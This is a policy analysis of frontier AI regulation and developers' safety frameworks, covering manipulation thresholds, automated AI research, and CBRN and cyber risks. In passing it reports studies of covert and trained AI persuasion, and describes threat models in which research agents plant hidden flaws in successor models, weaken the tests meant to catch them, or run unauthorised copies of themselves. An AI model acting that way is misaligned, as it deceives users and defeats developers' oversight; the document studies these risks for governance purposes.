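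OpenAI has taken the opposite view since April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. He described AI's persuasive capabilities in politics as "still a contested issue".

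Usage policies are a weak substitute for a threshold because a ban doesn't measure how much damage someone could do by breaking it. OpenAI also forbids people to make biological weapons with its products, but it still tracks its models' biological capabilities. A pandemic would be far worse than a dishonest campaign, which is a good reason for OpenAI to set a higher threshold for persuasion, but a weaker reason to have none.

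In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for risks that need more study. He considered its inclusion one of the best features of the framework's first version. He also rejected defending only against dangers that a company can already describe in detail.

Other critics doubt that a code of practice is the right instrument. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* argued that the second draft's provision on large-scale election interference would be hard to apply and gave providers wide discretion to decide when manipulation had occurred. The objection to this discretion would apply equally to a state law that let developers choose their own thresholds.

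American legislators also have to consider the First Amendment. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated large social media companies' freedom of speech by requiring them to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish a threshold for political manipulation might face a similar challenge, because a company would have to say where legitimate persuasion ends. This could help explain why the state laws leave manipulation out, but it is an inference from the case law, and the statutes do not give it as a reason.

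### What makes a model persuasive

The argument that manipulation is too speculative to be a mandatory domain depends partly on how well models can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

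Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation, which is prominent in the EU definition, added less than half a point on average. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points.

Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect in some cases. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

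That result fits poorly with the Code's focus on risks specific to the most capable models. A campaign could apparently get much of the persuasive benefit from a model that runs on a laptop, and a frontier developer's safeguards wouldn't stop that campaign.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling another model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

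In the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, models competed against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the models shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

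The models' advantage over debaters came largely from volume. A model wrote almost 300 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only matched debaters who had practised against the AI. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

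The effect extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Models can promote false beliefs as well as correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially, though later corrections reversed the increases in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

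These findings give some support to OpenAI's reliance on rules for model behaviour, since a well-trained model can refuse. They are less reassuring about open models, because a user can remove a truthfulness instruction and often the safeguards too.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not protect them much. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, did not detect a smaller effect when participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. The effect was much smaller when models were told to argue without evidence. If the same is true of harmful persuasion, labeling a chatbot as a persuader would make it more honest but not much less persuasive.

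### From one conversation to an election

Most of these effects are changes of opinion measured minutes after a single paid conversation, and they fade. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked to GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of the effect a month later. When the 2026 study followed up 2,782 people after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

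A more realistic test found less influence from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

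Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. The result is relevant to the EU definition, which emphasises influence that people can't detect, because hidden influence was the weaker kind in this experiment. Still, the experiment covered only one economic policy, and a covert campaign might raise its subject more often than ordinary users do. Even one percentage point could matter in a very close referendum if the effect held across millions of voters.

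There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive models, but finds no evidence of matching real-world effects. He contrasts this with a study of voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with AI had effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The absence of visible effects counts against the more alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about covert operations, which are designed to go unnoticed, and about campaigns, which have only begun to adopt the technology. American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered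 by AI* (2026).

None of these experiments followed voters through a whole campaign in which rival parties used persuasive models. The parties' messages might cancel each other out, or voters might stop replying to the models. There is also little evidence about the EU definition's other target, high-stakes decision-makers. A minister may know the subject better than a survey participant, but may also consult the same model every day for years.

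Models are already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations, which is enough to justify testing for manipulation, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they can reliably change the outcome of an election.

### Which developers have a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025.

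Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it assesses harmful manipulation, along with the Code's other three specified risks, under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

| Developer | Threshold for manipulation in its main safety policy | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
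| OpenAI | Removed in April 2025 | Model Spec, limits on political use, misuse investigations |
| Google DeepMind | Added in September 2025 | Experiments with human participants |
| Anthropic | None listed | Assessment under its Frontier Compliance Framework |

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (through its parent, Google) have signed the Code, so all three need measurable, capability-based tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec and usage rules restrict what a model or user may do but don't define levels of ability, so OpenAI needs to set out its tiers in another document. Anthropic's assessment satisfies the Code only if it also includes tiers.

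Other signatories must meet the same requirement, but the public may never see how they do it. American laws require publication only for catastrophic risk, so a company can keep its manipulation thresholds private more easily than its thresholds for biological weapons.

### Can a developer measure the threshold?

Google DeepMind's threshold, the most useful public example, applies to a model whose manipulative abilities could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm reasonably expected to result. A developer can measure a change in belief, but this wording leaves several choices open.

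If the company defined a "substantial" change as ten points on a 100-point scale, the result would depend on when the second survey took place. The models in the 2026 contest would have exceeded the threshold immediately after the conversation, at 12.9 points, but fallen far below it at the later follow-up, at 1.9.

In DeepMind's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, and compared it with one-sided information cards. Participants made choices about public policy, investments and health supplements. In some groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

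On public policy, both versions generally changed beliefs more than the cards did. The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when it only had the hidden goal, but the version told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing people's minds. Counting manipulative replies would therefore be a convenient way to define a tier but a poor guide to the model's influence. Measuring belief change instead would also count people who changed their minds for good reasons.

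The word "systematically" is also hard to apply because results vary by country and subject. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the health experiments produced weaker and more mixed results than those on policy and finance. A developer that tested only British voters could easily misjudge its model's effect on Indian investors.

The harm is the hardest part of the threshold to measure. Researchers can't ethically ruin people's finances or health to test whether a model can do it, so DeepMind used invented funds and supplements, with only small bonuses at stake. How severe real harm would be also depends on how many people use the model and who directs it. The company has to estimate these factors, as it would for a biological attack.

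A developer could make the capability part measurable by setting numerical thresholds in advance. For example, a tier might begin when a model shifts opinion by ten points more than a leaflet with the same arguments, measured one month after the conversation in at least three countries. The test should use a version of the model trained and prompted to persuade, to match what attackers could achieve.

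A tier set at the level of the best human persuaders would be simpler, but frontier models have already passed that level in text conversations, so a developer would still need a higher tier.

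## Is automated AI research a mandated domain?

No developer has to set a threshold for automated AI research, because California, New York, Illinois and the EU all leave it off their lists of mandated domains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set one anyway, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold.

Automated AI research ranges from an engineer asking a model to write some training code to a model designing its own successor without human input, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The legal texts cover this work only indirectly, through other risks.

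### The EU's indirect route

The Code treats automated AI research as a possible cause of systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition, the ability "to automate AI research and development" is one of 14 model capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for risks. A separate entry covers models that can copy or improve themselves.

The definition of loss of control also mentions models "autonomously creating or improving AI models", but only in a list of things from which the risk "may emerge". This is weaker than the CBRN and cyber definitions, whose examples are a minimum. A signatory could base all its loss of control tiers on whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown, and never measure how much of the company's research the model could do. The AI Office could reply that the signatory had ignored an obvious cause of the risk, but it could not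 cite a specific rule.

The Code's first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed automated research as a systemic risk in its own right because it "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and make that development unpredictable. The second draft, a month later, moved it under loss of control. The most likely reason is that the drafters wanted to separate risks from their causes. The first draft had also listed the "ability to train other models" as a dangerous capability, so much the same thing appeared as both a risk and a cause.

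The move made the list tidier but dropped the original concern, which was speed. Suppose a developer supervises its research agents perfectly and never loses control of them. With their help, it reaches a level of hacking ability in four months that it had expected to take a year. The cyber offence rules will apply to the new model, but the developer will have eight fewer months to prepare for it.

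A signatory can still add automated research through its own search for systemic risks. Automated research is a better candidate than most because it depends on frontier capabilities and could cause other systemic risks very quickly. A developer that wanted to leave it out would probably argue that research inside one company doesn't spread across the value chain.

Faster research can also make the Code's testing schedule less effective. Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. If research doubles in speed, twice as much new capability can build up between tests held every three months. A trigger based on compute has a similar weakness if the agents find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

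### The state laws' indirect route

The state laws reach automated research through the control prong and the duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, stresses that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover large-scale risks "resulting from internal use" of a developer's models. Using a model to improve other models is clearly internal use, and such a model may never be released to customers.

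AI research agents may have access to training code, model weights and large amounts of computing power. They could plant a hidden flaw in the next model, weaken the tests meant to catch it, or run an unauthorised copy of themselves on the developer's servers. To meet this duty, a developer that relies heavily on such agents should assess whether any of these actions could lead to a catastrophe.

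But the duty covers only catastrophic risk as the laws define it, so the developer has to identify how the research could lead to a risk under one of the three prongs and to harm above the statutory minimum. If it concludes that its agents will mainly make the next model arrive in spring instead of autumn, the laws don't require it to do anything about that speedup.

### Why speed fits badly with a single incident

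Developers track automated research mainly because safeguards take time. Suppose a company needs six months to build and test protections against biological misuse once it foresees a dangerous capability. If research doubles in speed, the model changes as much in those six months as it used to in a year, and the protections may be out of date when they are ready. The same applies to protections against cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, so faster research can raise every listed risk even if no list includes it. Governments also have less time to notice what is happening.

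The other concern is that each generation of models would shape the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour becomes much more important. A flaw that a human team might have caught could pass from one model to all its successors.

The state definition concerns a single incident. In a hypothetical case, a developer hands most of its research to a model in March. By September, the developer has a far more capable successor, and its safety team has had time for only half the usual tests. In November, a terrorist uses the successor to make a pathogen that kills 200 people.

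The single incident is the release of the pathogen, which falls under the weapons prong. The decision that did most to cause it was made in March, when no one was hurt and no one could have said whether it would lead to a pathogen release, a cyberattack or no harm. A court might accept that the March decision contributed materially to the deaths. But a developer applying the test in March would have to show a foreseeable risk of a particular kind of disaster, involving a model that didn't exist yet.

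### The developers' thresholds

The table uses version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and level | Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Pace of progress | An assessment of the danger in its Risk Reports |
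| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Help to staff | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability or pace | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
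| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace of progress | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Ability | The same review, with stricter security |

OpenAI's High level measures productivity, and a company could reach it well before its research doubled in speed. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 64, so research moves about 1.6 times as fast. The researchers would feel that their work had been transformed, but they would fall short of Anthropic's threshold because they would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

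Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy noticed that its two-years-in-one formula could refer either to overall progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 defined it more clearly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability progress, the more demanding of the two readings.

A different problem with a threshold based on pace is that a developer can confirm it only after crossing it. At OpenAI's Critical rate, three months of research would produce as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. If the company waited for several such months before calling a halt, much of the acceleration that worried it would already have happened. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning but is harder to define.

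OpenAI judged in August 2025 that GPT-5 was below its High level, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its thresholds that November. Newer models have since replaced both, and the most recent evidence comes from Anthropic.

### How much research AI already does

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its systems, a figure that *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats sceptically. The figure is a poor measure of research because the 80% could include a lot of routine code, and the remaining 20% could include most of the ideas. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading laboratories disclosed in the same week in September that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself.

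METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By a rough calculation, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, just below a doubling. METR described its estimate as substantially uncertain, so the true figure could easily be above or below a doubling.

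Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's review and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important step. METR did have extensive access to private data, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

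Anthropic's position changed within days. In a stock market filing on 2 November, it disclosed that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, that no current model had done so, and that it had once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, adds that the company reserved the right to rewrite the policy. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

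As Zinner explains, these statements don't contradict each other, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the whole company. They do show a mismatch with the law. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides whether *a model* has dangerous capabilities, and the EU Code requires tiers based on model capabilities, but Anthropic has met its threshold without identifying any model that meets it. If the company used this threshold in its EU framework, it would probably need to add a test of what an individual model can do.

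A filing before a stock market launch is also an unusual place to disclose information about a safety threshold. Investors may well see faster research as good news, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to announce it. It also had a legal reason to be accurate, because a company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. Its admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is more convincing than the rest of the disclosure because it makes the company look worse.

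### Proposals to regulate it

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 and similar laws, on the same day as Anthropic's second filing. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and argues that California will need to respond to the "novel challenges" of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI fully automating AI research. It also warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave society exposed.

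On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

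In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act the next day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it as a federal minimum that states could exceed. A discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

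The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They see the timetable as the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for three years' worth of progress at double the earlier pace.

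*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned a stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

None of these proposals simply adds automated research to the existing lists of domains. If it were added to SB 53's list, each developer would choose its own threshold. The SAFE AI Act and Newsom's recommendations would let a government body set the limit, leaving developers much less discretion than they have over biological weapons today.

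Anthropic has taken both sides on whether automated AI research should be a mandated domain. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says, citing Politico, that the government could block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. These grounds, which don't include automated research, carry the same minimum level of harm as in California.

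Three days after Politico's story, Anthropic published a roadmap suggesting that rules on dangerous releases might need to be paired with rules on the pace of development. The company plans to publish a framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

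In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined their argument and found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but was much less certain how far it would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. It still favoured some preparation. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

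### A means rather than a harm

One objection to making automated AI research a mandatory domain is that it hurts nobody by itself. Knowing how to grow a virus doesn't either, and every framework has a threshold for that, but the disaster that knowledge could cause is fairly specific. Faster AI research could lead to a pathogen, a cancer drug or both, and a developer can't estimate the casualties as it can for a biological attack.

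This objection is serious for the state laws because they have a harm floor. Adding automated research as a fourth prong of the definition would achieve little, since the developer would still have to foresee a specific incident. A legislature would need to create a separate duty outside the definition. The objection is much weaker against the EU Code, which already requires tiers for loss of control regardless of what harm would follow. The Code's first draft showed that automated research could go on the same list.

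### Would ordinary productivity gains trip it?

The other objection is that a legal threshold might apply to companies that are simply using good software. Researchers at a July 2025 CSET workshop discussed both the prospect of runaway acceleration and the view that AI research tools are a mundane extension of what programmers already had. The evidence from 2026 makes the latter view harder to hold for Anthropic, but it may still be right for many other companies.

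The strength of this objection depends on what the law would measure. OpenAI's High level would be a bad legal limit, because any company whose engineers had excellent coding assistants might cross it. A limit based on pace would cover far fewer companies, but someone would have to work out why the pace had increased. A laboratory that doubled its staff and computing power might also speed up, and METR could give only an uncertain estimate of how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. A company just over the limit would have good reason to dispute such an estimate.

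Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Human oversight is one possible dividing line. An inspector could check who approves what without having to measure progress. But this test would raise the same difficulty as "meaningful" oversight in the states' autonomous crime prong. If one engineer approves 400 changes a day to the code that trains the next model, a person is involved but probably isn't providing much oversight.

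Both objections are weak against a duty to measure and report. A legislature could require large developers to track how quickly their models are improving, estimate how much of that comes from AI, and test for the existing domains more often when the pace increases. Such a duty wouldn't need a casualty count or an agreed danger line, and an excellent coding assistant would trigger only some paperwork and earlier tests. It would also deal with the problem Anthropic admitted in its filing, because a company that has to report its pace every few months is less likely to notice an acceleration only after it has happened.

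The case for a cap is harder to judge because a regulator would need to know what rate of progress is too fast, and the evidence so far comes mostly from one company, with the most useful parts redacted.

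## Do developers' published frameworks cover the mandated domains?

Large developers set thresholds for automated AI research although no law requires them to. They cover the domains named in the laws less consistently. All seven developers compared below have a threshold that covers chemical and biological weapons, and all seven address cyberattack in at least one document. None of the documents sets a threshold for murder, theft or extortion by an unsupervised model, and few of the thresholds for loss of control would let an outsider tell whether a model had reached them.

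### The documents

Most of these companies have revised their frameworks since the EU Code and the first state law appeared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from 30 June. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) are older.

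Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document, written for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Microsoft's policy has the same name.

Developers use "threshold" in two ways. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, separates "enabling capability thresholds" from thresholds for deciding whether training or deployment is acceptable. Enabling capability thresholds identify abilities that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The table covers this kind, because SB 53 requires developers to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's tiers are also based on capabilities.

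In the table, "shared" means that a domain falls under a threshold for a wider category, "named" means that the document mentions the risk but sets no threshold for it, and "tiers" means that Anthropic says it evaluates the risk in tiers. The Google DeepMind row takes its levels from version 3.0 but merges two domains, as version 3.1 does. The Microsoft row follows the list of high-risk capabilities that the company gave to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which developers describe their safety practices. The xAI row uses the version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) dated 31 December, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53.

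| Document | Chemical, biological | Radiological, nuclear | Cyberattack | Autonomous crime | Loss of control | Manipulation | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Threshold | None | None | None | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | Tiers | Tiers | Tiers | None | Tiers | Tiers | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Threshold | Named | Threshold | None | Named | None | Threshold |
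| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Shared | Threshold | None | Shared | Threshold | Threshold |
| Meta | Threshold | None | Threshold | None | Threshold | None | None |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Shared | Threshold | None | Shared | None | Shared |
| Amazon | Threshold | Shared | Threshold | None | None | None | Threshold |
| xAI | Shared | Shared | Shared | Named | Threshold | None | None |

A "none" for a public policy doesn't prove that the company has broken a promise. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU Code and so need tiers for manipulation, but they may have put them in the unredacted framework they send to the AI Office. xAI's newer version follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter in setting out the interests at risk, and lets the company assess other risks where they are relevant to a model. Meta refused to sign the Code and never promised to set tiers for manipulation.

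### Radiological and nuclear weapons

None of the main policies has a threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons alone. Anthropic's voluntary policy and Meta's framework set weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological agents. OpenAI lists "Nuclear and Radiological" as a research category, which it uses for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't meet its criteria for a threshold. To warrant a threshold, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

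A nuclear explosion is clearly severe, so OpenAI presumably doubts that a model would add much to the risk. That is reasonable, because the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, and a chatbot can't supply either.

A developer that dismisses nuclear and radiological risks because uranium is hard to get has addressed only nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so a thief might need advice more than rare materials. Such an attack might kill few people but contaminate a business district badly enough to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, which would exceed the minimum harm set in the state laws.

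Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon use a single CBRN category that nominally covers all four types of weapon, but tests can show that a model is below the threshold only for the types they cover. If a developer runs ten virology tests, finds little uplift and reports that its model is below the CBRN threshold, it has learned nothing about radioactive sources. The EU Code and the state laws also group the four types together, so neither requires separate thresholds. Both still require developers to consider radiological risks, and a developer that calls those risks immaterial under the state laws needs some evidence.

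### Two thresholds for the same weapons

Developers agree most on biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published thresholds were typically slight variations on the same test, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Differences in wording can still change which models meet a threshold.

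Anthropic's first threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Microsoft's covers a model that gives "significant capability uplift to an actor" seeking a CBRN weapon, so it also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and it doesn't limit who the actor is. Anthropic's threshold is easier to test because it specifies the background of the people being helped, and a team can recruit people with that background, such as biology graduates.

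A model might be too terse and technical to help a graduate, but still cut the time an experienced chemist needs to make a known nerve agent from a year to two months. Microsoft's wording plainly covers this case, but Anthropic's first threshold doesn't, because the chemist has much more than a basic background.

Anthropic's second threshold probably doesn't cover it either. It concerns *novel* weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold when it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The hypothetical user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

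The experienced chemist therefore falls between the two thresholds. A model this useful to a chemist would often also be useful to a graduate, so the gap may matter less than the wording suggests. It still matters legally, because the state laws cover "expert-level" help regardless of who receives it, and the EU's CBRN definition includes help that increases the impact an attacker could achieve.

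The thresholds also need a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual comparison as one with "other available resources". Under that baseline, if a free model can already guide a novice through making a toxin, an equally dangerous new model adds almost nothing and could stay below the threshold. Some developers avoid this by fixing the baseline in the past. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021. The state laws are also closer to a fixed baseline, because a developer can't treat another foundation model's answer as public information.

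Anthropic's voluntary policy also focuses on much larger disasters than the state laws do. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly doesn't adopt any statutory definition. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would cause almost ten times as many casualties as California's minimum, but it would be hard to call it a threat to global systems.

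### Help for hackers or attacks by the model alone

Published thresholds for cyberattack differ on whether they measure how much a model helps people or what it can do alone. Microsoft and Amazon measure help, and Amazon's threshold is met when a model gives a moderately skilled person enough assistance to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also measured help, and its threshold was met when a model's help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale.

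OpenAI's thresholds put more weight on automation. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.

A threshold based on automation fits the part of the state laws that covers autonomous crime well, but it can miss help to skilled hackers, which the EU's definition also covers. A threshold based on how much a model helps attackers usually catches both dangers. Amazon's threshold, which assumes a moderately skilled attacker, still leaves a small gap because a model might help only experts.

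None of these thresholds specifies a test score that would show a model has reached it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, gives an example of one. Its sample tier begins when a model can autonomously carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to employ human experts. A model meets this threshold if, after a serious effort to draw out its abilities, it solves at least half of a set of hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Before any safety margin is applied, a model that solved 8 out of 20 would not reach the tier.

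Like OpenAI's, METR's tier measures only what a model can do alone. The template points developers to other work for tiers based on how much a model helps attackers, and METR doesn't claim that the draft would reduce risks to acceptable levels. But the eight-hour figure is specific enough that an outsider could propose four hours instead, which isn't possible with a phrase like "severe scale".

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack, which is odd given that an Anthropic model attacked three organisations during testing. The company does have safeguards. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), it gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, and security professionals can apply for access to restricted uses of some models. But the voluntary policy doesn't specify in advance what level of hacking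 ability would lead Anthropic to restrict its next model in the same way.

### Crimes by an unsupervised model

Almost none of the frameworks cover autonomous crime. The December 2025 version of xAI's framework comes closest, because it covers catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term, which includes murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model. But it sets no threshold for these crimes, and its own two categories are malicious use and loss of control.

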